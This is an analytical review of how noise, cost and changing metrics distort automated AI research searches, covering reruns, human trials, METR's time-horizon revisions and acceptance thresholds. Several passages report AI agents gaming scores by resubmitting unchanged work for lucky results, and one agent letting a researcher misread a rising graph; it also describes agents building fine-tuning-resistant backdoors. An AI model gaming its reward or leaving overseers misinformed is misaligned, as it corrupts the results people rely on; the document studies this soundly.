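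A single noisy score is a poor estimate, so good researchers repeat their measurements. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automated researcher re-ran an unchanged configuration on other seeds to find out how noisy the evaluation was. These checks made up 3 of the 46 iterations that its loop discarded. *AutoScientists* (2026) builds repetition into its search. If a new program beats the current best program by less than twice the noise floor, the system runs it again with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs score better than the current best.

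Repeating a run can lower or raise the risk of accepting a false improvement, depending on how the agent uses the results. If a change has no effect and the incumbent's score is accurate, the change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the incumbent in a single run, a 1 in 4 chance of beating it in both of two runs, and a 3 in 4 chance of beating it in at least one. Two runs therefore halve the risk under the *AutoScientists* rule, which requires both to beat the incumbent, and raise it by half under a rule that keeps the best score. The loop in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* kept anything that beat the record, so a rerun meant only to check the noise would have become the new incumbent if it beat the record by luck.

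Frequent re-testing does not prove that an agent is seeking a lucky score. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) scored agents on the true value of their final choice, so a lucky measurement could not raise their score, and three of five models still spent most of their measurements on re-tests.

One argument against the scoring rule is that it rewards the behaviour researchers complain about. Zanolini and Le prove that, if errors are independent and normally distributed, any payment that rewards real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for a change that does nothing. A leaderboard of best scores works the same way, because a lucky reading can raise the record but an unlucky one can't lower it. It also favours noisier methods, since doubling the noise doubles the expected gain from re-running an unchanged method.

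Zanolini and Le also describe ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to improve a circuit, in which contestants did not need to submit repeatedly to benefit from luck. The contest derived its test inputs from each submission, so contestants could change a number that had no effect on the circuit and search on their own computers for a value that produced favourable inputs. Of 400 accepted entries, 19 were re-rolls of this kind. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs after submission. For contests with noisy scores, they propose charging a fee for each attempt, at least as large as the average payment for luck, and basing payment on fresh runs.

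The scoring rule explains most of what Arcadia saw, including why the agents returned to re-rolling after each intervention. It explains the polygon experiment less well, because the agent there knew that the final test was separate. The rule can also reward re-rolling when the resulting claim is false. In the concept-learning run, the agent knew that its near-duplicates were draws from the same noise, but the researcher read the rising graph without knowing this.

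## How do costly training runs and human studies limit the search?

Repeating a measurement is the honest way to find out whether a leading method is good or lucky, but each repeat uses time and money that could have gone to a new idea. A simple formula gives the budget for a search:

total cost = methods × seeds × (training + evaluation),

where the terms in brackets are the costs of one training run and one evaluation. With a fixed budget, using three seeds instead of one cuts the number of methods from 150 to 50. If the true quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.65 for the best of 150. Whether steadier scores are worth that loss depends on how noisy a single run is.

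The formula leaves out the agent's work, which it does once per method however many seeds it trains. In the August study, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each fault and made about 150 scored attempts, so each attempt took at most 1.6 agent-hours. Training took about half an hour, and reading, writing, code review and evaluation took the rest. If an agent had to repeat only the training, three seeds would take 2.6 hours per method, and about 90 methods would fit into the same time. If evaluation also has to be repeated for each seed and takes up most of the remaining hour, the number is closer to 50.

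Chen and colleagues trained each of the 30 ideas from human researchers with three seeds, which took 90 runs. Using three seeds for each of the agents' 1,601 methods would have taken about 3,200 extra runs.

### Waiting for results

Researchers can train three seeds at once on three graphics processors (GPUs), which avoids the extra delay but still adds to the cost. But more hardware cannot shorten the time between trying an idea and seeing its score. Each agent in the August study had time for about 30 attempts. Using fifty agents instead of five would have produced about 1,500 attempts, but still only about 30 rounds to learn from earlier results.

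If all ideas came from one fixed pool, doubling the number of attempts from 150 to 300 would raise the expected quality of the best idea from 2.65 to 2.88 standard deviations above the mean. One extra round of learning would help as much if it raised the average quality of later ideas by a quarter of a standard deviation. Short training runs are valuable because they leave time for more of these rounds. Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly so that each fine-tuning run would take less than two hours. Each of their nine agents worked for about 89 hours, enough for roughly 45 two-hour runs one after another.

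### What one result cost

The August study's two week-long searches used far more compute per attempt than its main experiments. Each of the twelve agents had eight H100 data-centre GPUs, so together they reserved 12 × 8 × 168 = 16,128 GPU-hours in a week.

| Search | Results | Average time between results | GPU-hours per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault, small model | about 150 in up to 48 hours | 19 minutes | 0.5 |
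| Ten dimensions, 32 billion parameters | 340 in a week | 30 minutes | 47 |
| Ten dimensions, 72 billion parameters | 227 in a week | 44 minutes | 71 |

The figures of 47 and 71 include hours when an agent was reading or writing and its GPUs may have been idle, while 0.5 counts only training. If each agent in the main study kept one GPU for the full 48 hours, the comparable figure for that study would be 1.6, and a result on the 32-billion-parameter model would still have used about 30 times as much GPU time.

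The larger models also shift the main expense from the agent's model use to training. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, training cost about $1.50 per method in the main study, while the agent's model use cost about $6. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the GPUs cost about $140 per checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model), while the agent's model use cost about $24, if it again came to $4 an hour. An extra seed therefore cost much less than a new idea in the main study, but it would have been the larger expense in the week-long runs.

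Human ideas cost more than either. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. The maximum of $1,200 per idea is more than the agents' model use cost for an entire search on one fault.

More computing time did not always produce a better method. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted the winning method 80 hours before the search ended, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. The agents had about 7,700 GPU-hours reserved during those 80 hours.

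Tight limits on time and money restrict both how many ideas a search can test and which kinds. For the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the search tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, roughly one every 70 minutes. To keep this loop cheap and fast, Chen and colleagues let the agent change only the training data, not the training method. That could have excluded better solutions, since their sycophancy experiments on a small model found that the training objective mattered a great deal. In the main study, agents rarely proposed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its own outputs, because it would have exceeded the half-hour limit on one GPU.

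### One audit instead of 30 to 50 evaluations

The week-long runs also needed more evaluation because they covered ten safety dimensions at once. With three to five benchmarks per dimension, every checkpoint would have needed 30 to 50 evaluations, or 6,000 to 10,000 answers at the main study's average of 200 items per benchmark.

Chen and colleagues instead ran one Petri audit of 548 conversations and had an AI judge rate each conversation on all ten dimensions. The judge also rated over-refusal and whether the model seemed to recognise it was being tested, which required no extra conversations. An audit conversation costs more than a benchmark answer because it needs a second model to play the user, so the saving is smaller than it would appear from the counts alone.

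The audit probably measures each dimension less precisely than it would if all 548 conversations tested that dimension. A conversation that tempts a model to lie, for example, gives little evidence about how it handles sexual content. If the scenarios were divided evenly among the ten dimensions, about 55 would target each. A judge's systematic errors could also affect all ten ratings at once. The over-refusal rating came from adversarial conversations, which may contain few of the harmless requests that a model should accept.

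The larger runs also gave up Petri as an independent check, because its scores now guided the search.

Using fewer benchmarks also saves on evaluation, but in the August study the gains mostly failed to carry over to benchmarks that a team had not optimised. When one team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On the two benchmarks the team had dropped, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Chen and colleagues then gave three teams of eight agents one jailbreak benchmark each. The median agent's best method closed 24% to 79% of the headroom on its own benchmark, depending on the team. On the tests a team had not optimised, its winning method changed the score by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

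### A laboratory trial as a measurement

Some safety questions require human participants. One is whether language models help beginners carry out dangerous biological work. Benchmarks can test what a model knows about laboratory methods, but not whether a beginner can use its advice in a lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Seventy-seven could use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 on average, so this one comparison took about 22,600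 hours of their time. At an assumed $15 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $340,000.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models greatly reducing the completion rate or more than doubling it.

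The size of the groups and the base rate show what the trial could have detected. Let p₀ be the completion rate without language models, p₁ the rate with them, and n the number of people per group. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest detectable difference is approximately

p₁ − p₀ = (1.64 + 0.84) × √((p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n).

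With p₀ = 6.6% and n = 76, the solution is p₁ = 20%. Language models would have had to triple the completion rate for the trial to detect their effect reliably. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 250 people per group, more than three times as many.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, also well above the actual rates. After a poor guess about the base rate, an eight-week trial is much harder to repeat than a half-hour training job.

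Measuring finer outcomes can yield more information from the same participants. The group with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group got through. These 22 comparisons are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one.

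A search could not use such an eight-week trial as its score, because thirty rounds of learning would take more than four and a half years. An agent in the August study got thirty rounds in 48 hours. The language models would also change during the search. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial, and participants in the language-model group gained access to both.

### Human judges of AI debates

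Other human studies, such as those of AI debate, are much cheaper. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Debate is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, so the natural metric is how often judges choose correctly.

For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 people to judge one debate each about a detective story. They paid each judge $4.50 for a task they expected to take 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, so base pay came to $1,800 for about 100 hours of work. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: an early claim to anchor the judge, fallacies, jargon or extra length.

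Among the 369 people in the analysis, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Reliably detecting an 8.6-point shift for each trick would take about three and a half times as many participants and cost roughly $6,300 in base pay. A single study could afford this, but a search that needed the same precision for each of 150 debate formats would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

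Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept 507 responses. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in a comparison group where a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

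Part of the 16-point gain may be due to chance in the first set of answers, since human judges across the experiments started at 48.5% on average. Two other groups also read a debate individually before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points at the individual stage. The average gain over the three groups is about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect. The main debate group's final accuracy was 9 points higher than that of the group with a single adviser. These groups had about 90 and 80 people, so the difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points, and the advantage of debate over a single adviser is less certain than the main group's gain suggests.

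### What cheap substitutes save, and what they miss

Researchers usually respond to these costs by running a cheaper experiment. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that the savings always depend on extra assumptions. Using a smaller model allows a controlled experiment with many repeats, but the result may not hold for the larger model. Researchers can instead test the right model with a cheaper treatment or outcome, which may not represent the one they care about. Repeating the cheaper experiment cannot reveal either error.

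Testing ideas on small models saves most of the training cost, and some quantities scale predictably. König and colleagues cite developers who predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. But these predictions often fail when the training data or other settings change, and small models cannot show a behaviour that appears only in larger ones. Small models can also make a good idea look bad. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on their small models, and suggest they might work on more capable ones.

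In the August study, the chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues tested only one chosen method per fault on the larger models, so the result does not show whether the ranking of methods, which a search relies on, would be the same on a larger model.

Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that rankings on a small model only roughly predict rankings on a larger one. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) took seven recipes for selecting training data from a search on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on a 7-billion-parameter model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82. The two weakest recipes on the small model were also the weakest on the large one, but differences near the top largely disappeared. Three recipes that scored between 36.3 and 42.2 on the small model all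 scored between 51.8 and 51.9 on the large one.

The small model's learning rate also affects how well its results match those of large models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), rankings of training datasets from small models trained at standard learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with rankings from large models. With much smaller learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

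These correlations give a rough idea of when a substitute is worth using. If a cheap score has a correlation r with the true score, and both follow normal distributions, the method with the highest cheap score out of K has an expected true advantage over the average method of r times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With r = 0.75 and 150 methods, this is 0.75 × 2.65 = 1.99 standard deviations. A perfectly accurate test would achieve the same with about 27 methods. The substitute therefore finds better methods for the same money if it costs less than about a fifth as much as the accurate test. With r = 0.92, the threshold is about half. This calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same throughout the search, which is doubtful once the agents start to exploit errors in the cheap score.

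Half an hour of fine-tuning can show whether a method changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the change lasts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their safety gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Short training can also exaggerate a problem. König and colleagues describe privacy studies that fine-tune a model on the same examples several times, as a substitute for pretraining that takes less compute. In pretraining, a model usually sees an example once. Repetition makes the model memorise more, so these studies tend to overestimate how much private data a pretrained model would leak. A developer who relied on them might accept an unnecessary loss of performance to prevent leaks.

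Using AI judges instead of people can bring large savings. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, compared with 507 from people. But the AI judges did not respond to debate as people did. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe beforehand, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The AI judges may have differed from people partly because they already knew many of the answers and had less to gain. Even so, a search that used Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge might reject a form of debate that helps people.

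AI judges are safer as a filter before a human study. Liu and colleagues first had six language models judge each manipulated debate, and kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. This avoided paying people to judge manipulations that were unlikely to work, and the final result still came from human verdicts. However, the 8.6-point shift applies only to manipulations that had already swayed a model, not to rhetorical tricks in general.

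### Failures that take days to appear

Chen and colleagues worry that harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If so, they expect alignment to keep improving, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Suppose a failure occurs in 10% of two-day runs and a new training method halves that rate. By the sample-size formula for separate test sets, reliably detecting the improvement takes about 430 runs with each method. If running the agent costs $4 an hour, testing one method costs about $83,000, compared with about $6 of model use per method in the August study. If the failure occurs in only 1% of runs, each method needs about 4,700 runs.

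Safety research is at a disadvantage when it measures rare failures, because most runs without a failure look the same whether or not the training method worked, whereas nearly every attempt at a difficult task gives some information about capability. Long tests alone do not create this disadvantage, since some capability tests also take days.

Cheaper computing would reduce the cost and let researchers run all 430 tests at once, but the search would still be slow unless the agents also worked faster. At two days per round, 30 rounds of learning would take 60 days even with unlimited hardware.

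Better proxies could shorten the rounds. The PDF edition of the August study, published by Anthropic (2026), proposes training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that researchers run long experiments on the most promising ones. It also suggests that agents learn when to stop an experiment early and which short tests predict long-term results. These methods could plausibly save money, but the forecasting model needs results from past long experiments to learn from, and early stopping would miss a failure that appears only on the second day. Researchers would also have to keep checking the short tests against long runs, because a training method could remove the early warning signs without preventing the later failure.

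## What happens to measured progress when the metric changes?

Metric drift is a change in what a score measures while its name or role stays the same. Researchers cause it when they replace a long test with a short one, remove faulty questions or switch to a new AI judge. It matters in a search loop because the loop compares every new score with an old one.

Suppose the incumbent scored 70 under the old judge, and a new judge marks everything 6 points lower. A candidate that is truly 3 points better will score 67 and lose. If the new judge instead marks everything 6 points higher, a candidate that is 3 points worse will score 73 and count as the new best.

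### Which changes break a comparison

Whether old and new scores can still be compared depends on what changed and on what the researchers kept.

| What changes | Are old and new scores comparable? | What researchers need to have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Only on shared items, until the old models answer the new ones | Trained models |
| Prompts or agent software | Not until the old models run again | Trained models |
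| Judge model | Not until the new judge grades the old answers | Answers |
| Scoring code | Not until the new code grades the old answers | Answers |
| Weights | Yes, after recalculation | Score on each component |
| Baseline | Yes, after recalculation | Raw scores |
| Formula | Yes, after recalculation | Score on each benchmark |

Correcting a model's baseline changes the headroom closed by every method. Recalculating from the raw scores accounts for this, but it doesn't help when the starting models themselves differ. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the scores of their two week-long runs (21.61 and 38.66) as absolute numbers, because each run started from a different model.

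### The two August formulas

The main August study used a plain geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark. For the runs on ten safety dimensions, Chen and colleagues used a coverage-weighted version. If a method improves m of the ten dimensions, and c₁ to cₘ are the fractions of headroom it closes on those,

score = (m/10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ)^(1/m).

Suppose nine dimensions each close 30% of their headroom and the tenth closes none. The plain geometric mean is then 0, while the coverage-weighted score is 0.9 × 30% = 27%.

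Chen and colleagues explain that most of the ten dimensions were already close to the safe end of the scale before training, so a method could easily fail to improve one of them and score zero under the plain formula. With the coverage factor, a method that improves only one dimension still scores at most a tenth of the gap it closes on that dimension.

This explanation does not fit their two open models well. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10, the untrained models averaged 6.20 and 6.54 over the ten dimensions, which would be impossible if most dimensions were near 1. The explanation may better fit the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they trained in a similar setup.

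The change was still useful. Only 116 of the 340 submissions on the smaller model and 141 of the 227 on the larger one improved all ten dimensions. The plain formula would have given all the others zero, so the agents would have learned nothing from about two thirds of their attempts on the smaller model. Noise alone could produce many zeros. If it gave each dimension an independent 1 in 13 chance of measuring at or below its baseline, 55% of methods that truly improved all ten would score zero.

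The two formulas give the same result when a method improves every dimension. The winner on the smaller model improved every dimension, so it would also have won under the plain formula. The new formula could still have changed what the agents tried.

The new formula has a flaw of its own, which appears when the tenth dimension in the example moves:

| Headroom closed on the tenth dimension | Plain geometric mean | Coverage-weighted score |
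|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0% | 27.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 27.0% |
| 1% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 5% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| 10.5% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

A method that closes 1% of the headroom on the tenth dimension scores lower than one that closes none or even makes that dimension worse. The small improvement puts a very small number into the geometric mean, which lowers the score by more than the extra tenth of coverage raises it. With ten dimensions, improving the last one raises the score only if it closes more than about 35% as much headroom as the others typically do.

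This affected real scores. The winner on the smaller model closed 9.4% of the headroom on harmful uplift (help with dangerous activities) and scored 21.6. It would have scored 21.4 if it had left harmful uplift at its baseline, but only 20.3 if it had closed 5% of the headroom. Harmful uplift also got worse more often than any other dimension, in 135 of the 340 submissions. It may be hard to improve, but the formula gave the agents little reason to try. A separate rule rejected submissions with a significant drop on any dimension, but it applied only twice in that run and never in the other.

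### Three revisions of a public metric

The time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a well-documented example of a changing metric. METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

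In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that a model could easily game, or scoring errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of them. METR also moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

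The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. The seven models for which METR listed both scores stayed in the same order, but the horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. This raises the estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, called the faster estimate of AI progress the most relevant news. But the estimate changed because METR remeasured a subset of the same models, not because of any new model. The new figure may well be better. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised horizon measures a slightly different quantity.

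METR also ran some models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, which helps to separate the two changes. The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

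For o3, changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes and changing the software then adds 3. In the opposite order, the software subtracts 16 minutes and the tasks add 41. The tasks account for the rise in both cases, but the size of their effect depends on the order, and the confidence intervals are wider than any of these differences. A more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with the old software.

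Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems because those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so their estimates should agree much more closely.

METR's next revision changed only the formula, so METR could recalculate the horizons from stored results. The curve-fitting program had contained a penalty that made every curve too shallow (METR, 2026). The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, exaggerating the difference between them. METR removed it on 3 March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

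Even without the mistake, using other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The standard curve can also give a better model a lower score, as the coverage-weighted formula can. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

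Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Equal steps on the published scale may therefore represent different amounts of progress. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

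Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, changed its questions while keeping its name. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the test with 3,000 questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) lists 2,700, and the later version has 2,500. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, removed questions whose answers a model could find by searching and replaced some of them with questions held in reserve.

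A score on one version of a benchmark is a poor guide to the score on another unless someone has kept the model's answer to each question. Suppose a model answered 270 of 2,700 questions correctly, or 10%. If the new version dropped 200 questions and changed nothing else, the model could score anywhere from 2.8% to 10.8%, depending on how many of its correct answers were among those dropped. Replacement questions widen the range. Scale AI keeps the preview results on a separate leaderboard, which at least prevents readers from ranking the two sets of scores together.

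### New judges and new weights

Changing the grader can matter as much as changing the questions. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when it assesses their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The work may be no worse than before, but passing the tests is no longer enough if it fails in other ways.

Researchers who have kept the answers can measure the effect of a new AI judge by having it regrade them. Suppose it regrades 200 of the incumbent's answers, fails 16 that the old judge passed, and passes 4 that the old judge failed. The pass rate falls by 6 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points by the formula for paired differences.

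Anand found that judges also disagree about which models are better, so subtracting 6 points from every old score would not be safe. A stricter judge might take 2 points from a method that teaches plain refusals and 12 from one that teaches vague, hedged answers. Researchers therefore have to use the new judge to regrade every method still in contention. They can do this even if the provider has withdrawn the old judge, but they then can't grade new answers by the old standard.

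Arcadia Impact changed the scoring weights during its blog-post run, which came close to replacing the judge. The agents worked out that half of the score now came from an AI debater that judged the post. They started running debates on models of their own, concluded that the scores were noisy, and went back to resubmitting the same text.

The new weights may have increased the possible gain in score from re-rolling. One text received debate scores of both 5.75 and 3.0. If debates are marked out of 10 and count for half of a 100-point total, that difference changes the total by about 14 points.

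Changing a metric's weights can also change which draft leads, without any new submissions. Suppose one draft scores 80 for writing and 40 for debate, and another scores 65 and 60. The first leads by 70 to 63.75 when debate counts for a quarter of the total, but trails by 60 to 62.5 when debate counts for half. If the old totals stay on the leaderboard, agents will try to beat 70, even though neither draft scores that under the new weights.

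### When the agents build the metric

Arcadia's most successful run was on the backdoor task. The official test applied a fixed fine-tuning attack to each submitted model, then checked whether the backdoor and the model's general abilities remained. The agents reached the maximum score immediately, then built harder tests with stronger attacks and compared their methods on those. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. Arcadia considers the result correct and useful.

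Arcadia thinks the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. The rerun partly supports this, since its agents also built stronger attacks. But both runs used the same task, which offered an obvious way to make the test harder, while a task such as writing a blog post has no equivalent of a stronger attack.

Agents that write their own tests can also choose ones that suit their methods, and the official score would not show this, so someone has to check the tests as well as the results. Arcadia found this difficult because the agents' descriptions became harder to understand as the run went on. One submission was titled "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0", and the explanation that followed was equally obscure.

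Evidence from METR suggests that agents are worse at designing evaluations from scratch than at strengthening an existing attack, which is a narrower job because the agent already knows what the test is for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest results on tasks related to AI research. One task asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

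### Revise the metric or keep it fixed?

Errors are the clearest reason to revise a metric. If a scoring program marks correct work as wrong, keeping the program makes old and new scores comparable but leaves both wrong. Tasks that a model can game are a worse problem when agents are searching for higher scores, because the agents will find the loophole and base later work on it.

Saturation is a more gradual problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could set an upper limit. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR has since warned that its January suite is unreliable above 16 hours, and its November update added much longer and more open-ended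 tasks.

Safety benchmarks become less useful in the same way. Chen and colleagues accept only benchmarks that leave room to improve, and they expect to have to choose new ones as models become more capable. A team that repeated their study on a better model might therefore need different benchmarks for the same fault, and "headroom closed on deception" would then refer to a different test in each study.

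The argument for a fixed score is that every revision gives researchers another choice to make after seeing the results. METR found that leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% time horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. Five machine-learning tasks account for most of that drop. METR found no sign of cheating on them, and either version of the score would have been defensible. A developer that calculated both and published the higher one would overstate its progress, which is another form of the winner's curse.

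A fixed metric is usually better during a search, because agents need a stable target and researchers can see which methods would gain from a change. Between searches, researchers can fix errors and add harder items without favouring a method that is about to win. If agents are already exploiting a loophole, researchers have good reason to revise the metric during a search, provided they then rescore everything on the leaderboard.

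### Rescoring across versions

Researchers connect two versions of a metric by scoring the same set of models under both. The set should include weak methods and the untrained model as well as the leading methods, because a revision can affect them differently. Researchers also need to rescore the current best method before the search continues, and to give every published score a version number. METR's page shows versions 1.0 and 1.1, links to the data and code, and has a dated list of corrections.

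The untrained model also helps to show how much of an incumbent's drop comes from harder items and how much from luck. An incumbent was selected partly because it was lucky on the old items, so its score will tend to fall on any new ones (the winner's curse). Suppose it drops 9 points on the new version while the untrained model drops 3. The new items are then probably about 3 points harder, and much of the other 6 points may reflect the incumbent's luck on the old items. A researcher who rescored only the incumbent would think the new test was 9 points harder.

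Keeping the necessary files is fairly cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, and all 567 scored checkpoints from the two week-long August runs would take about 54 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $1,100 a month, roughly the GPU cost of producing eight of the smaller checkpoints. Saving only the weights that training changed could cost far less, and text answers take up almost no space.

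When a metric changes, rerunning the old models takes the most work. Chen and colleagues report re-audited scores for the week-long runs, and a second audit of all 567 checkpoints would need about 311,000 conversations. METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, and the other 19 would have taken about 19,000 runs.

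METR could not rescore some of those 19 models because their developers had withdrawn them. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the agent software, which would have altered the test again. METR instead combined their old scores with the new scores of later models and got the same overall doubling time as before, about 196 days. But when METR remeasured both GPT-4 versions, their horizons fell by a third or more. If the older models' horizons would also have fallen, the combined trend underestimates growth.

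Human studies have a similar limit, because beginners who have already done a laboratory task can't attempt a revised version as if they had never seen the first. If researchers had lost a trained model from the August study, they could rerun its training program, but the new copy would have its own seed error, so a difference between the old and new scores would no longer come from the metric alone.

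## Which rules for testing and accepting results reduce selection on noise?

Testing a promising method again before it becomes the incumbent guards against lucky results. Repeat tests use up part of the budget, so a search needs a rule for when a gain is large enough to accept without retesting.

### A threshold and a second seed

In *AutoScientists*, agents accept a program immediately if it beats the current one by more than 2σ, where σ is the noise floor, measured as the standard deviation between runs of the same program with different seeds. They confirm smaller gains with a second seed.

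If the candidate's and the incumbent's scores each come from a single run, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent clears the 2σ threshold about 8% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the threshold is only 1.41 standard deviations above zero. If the incumbent's score were accurate, the rate would be 2.3%.

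The second seed also stops fewer candidates than one might expect, because both runs are compared with the same incumbent score. If that score was unlucky, both runs will probably beat it. Overall, the rule accepts a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent about 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a loop that keeps any candidate with a better score. If the incumbent score were accurate, the rule would accept such a candidate 26% of the time.

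The noise floor is itself an estimate. Whenever the agents run a program twice, the system records the difference d between the two scores, and after n such pairs it calculates

σ = √(sum of d² / 2n).

It starts using the estimate of σ after three pairs and stops updating it after five. With five pairs, 95% of estimates fall between 0.4 and 1.6 times the true value, so a threshold set at twice the estimate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2 times the true σ.

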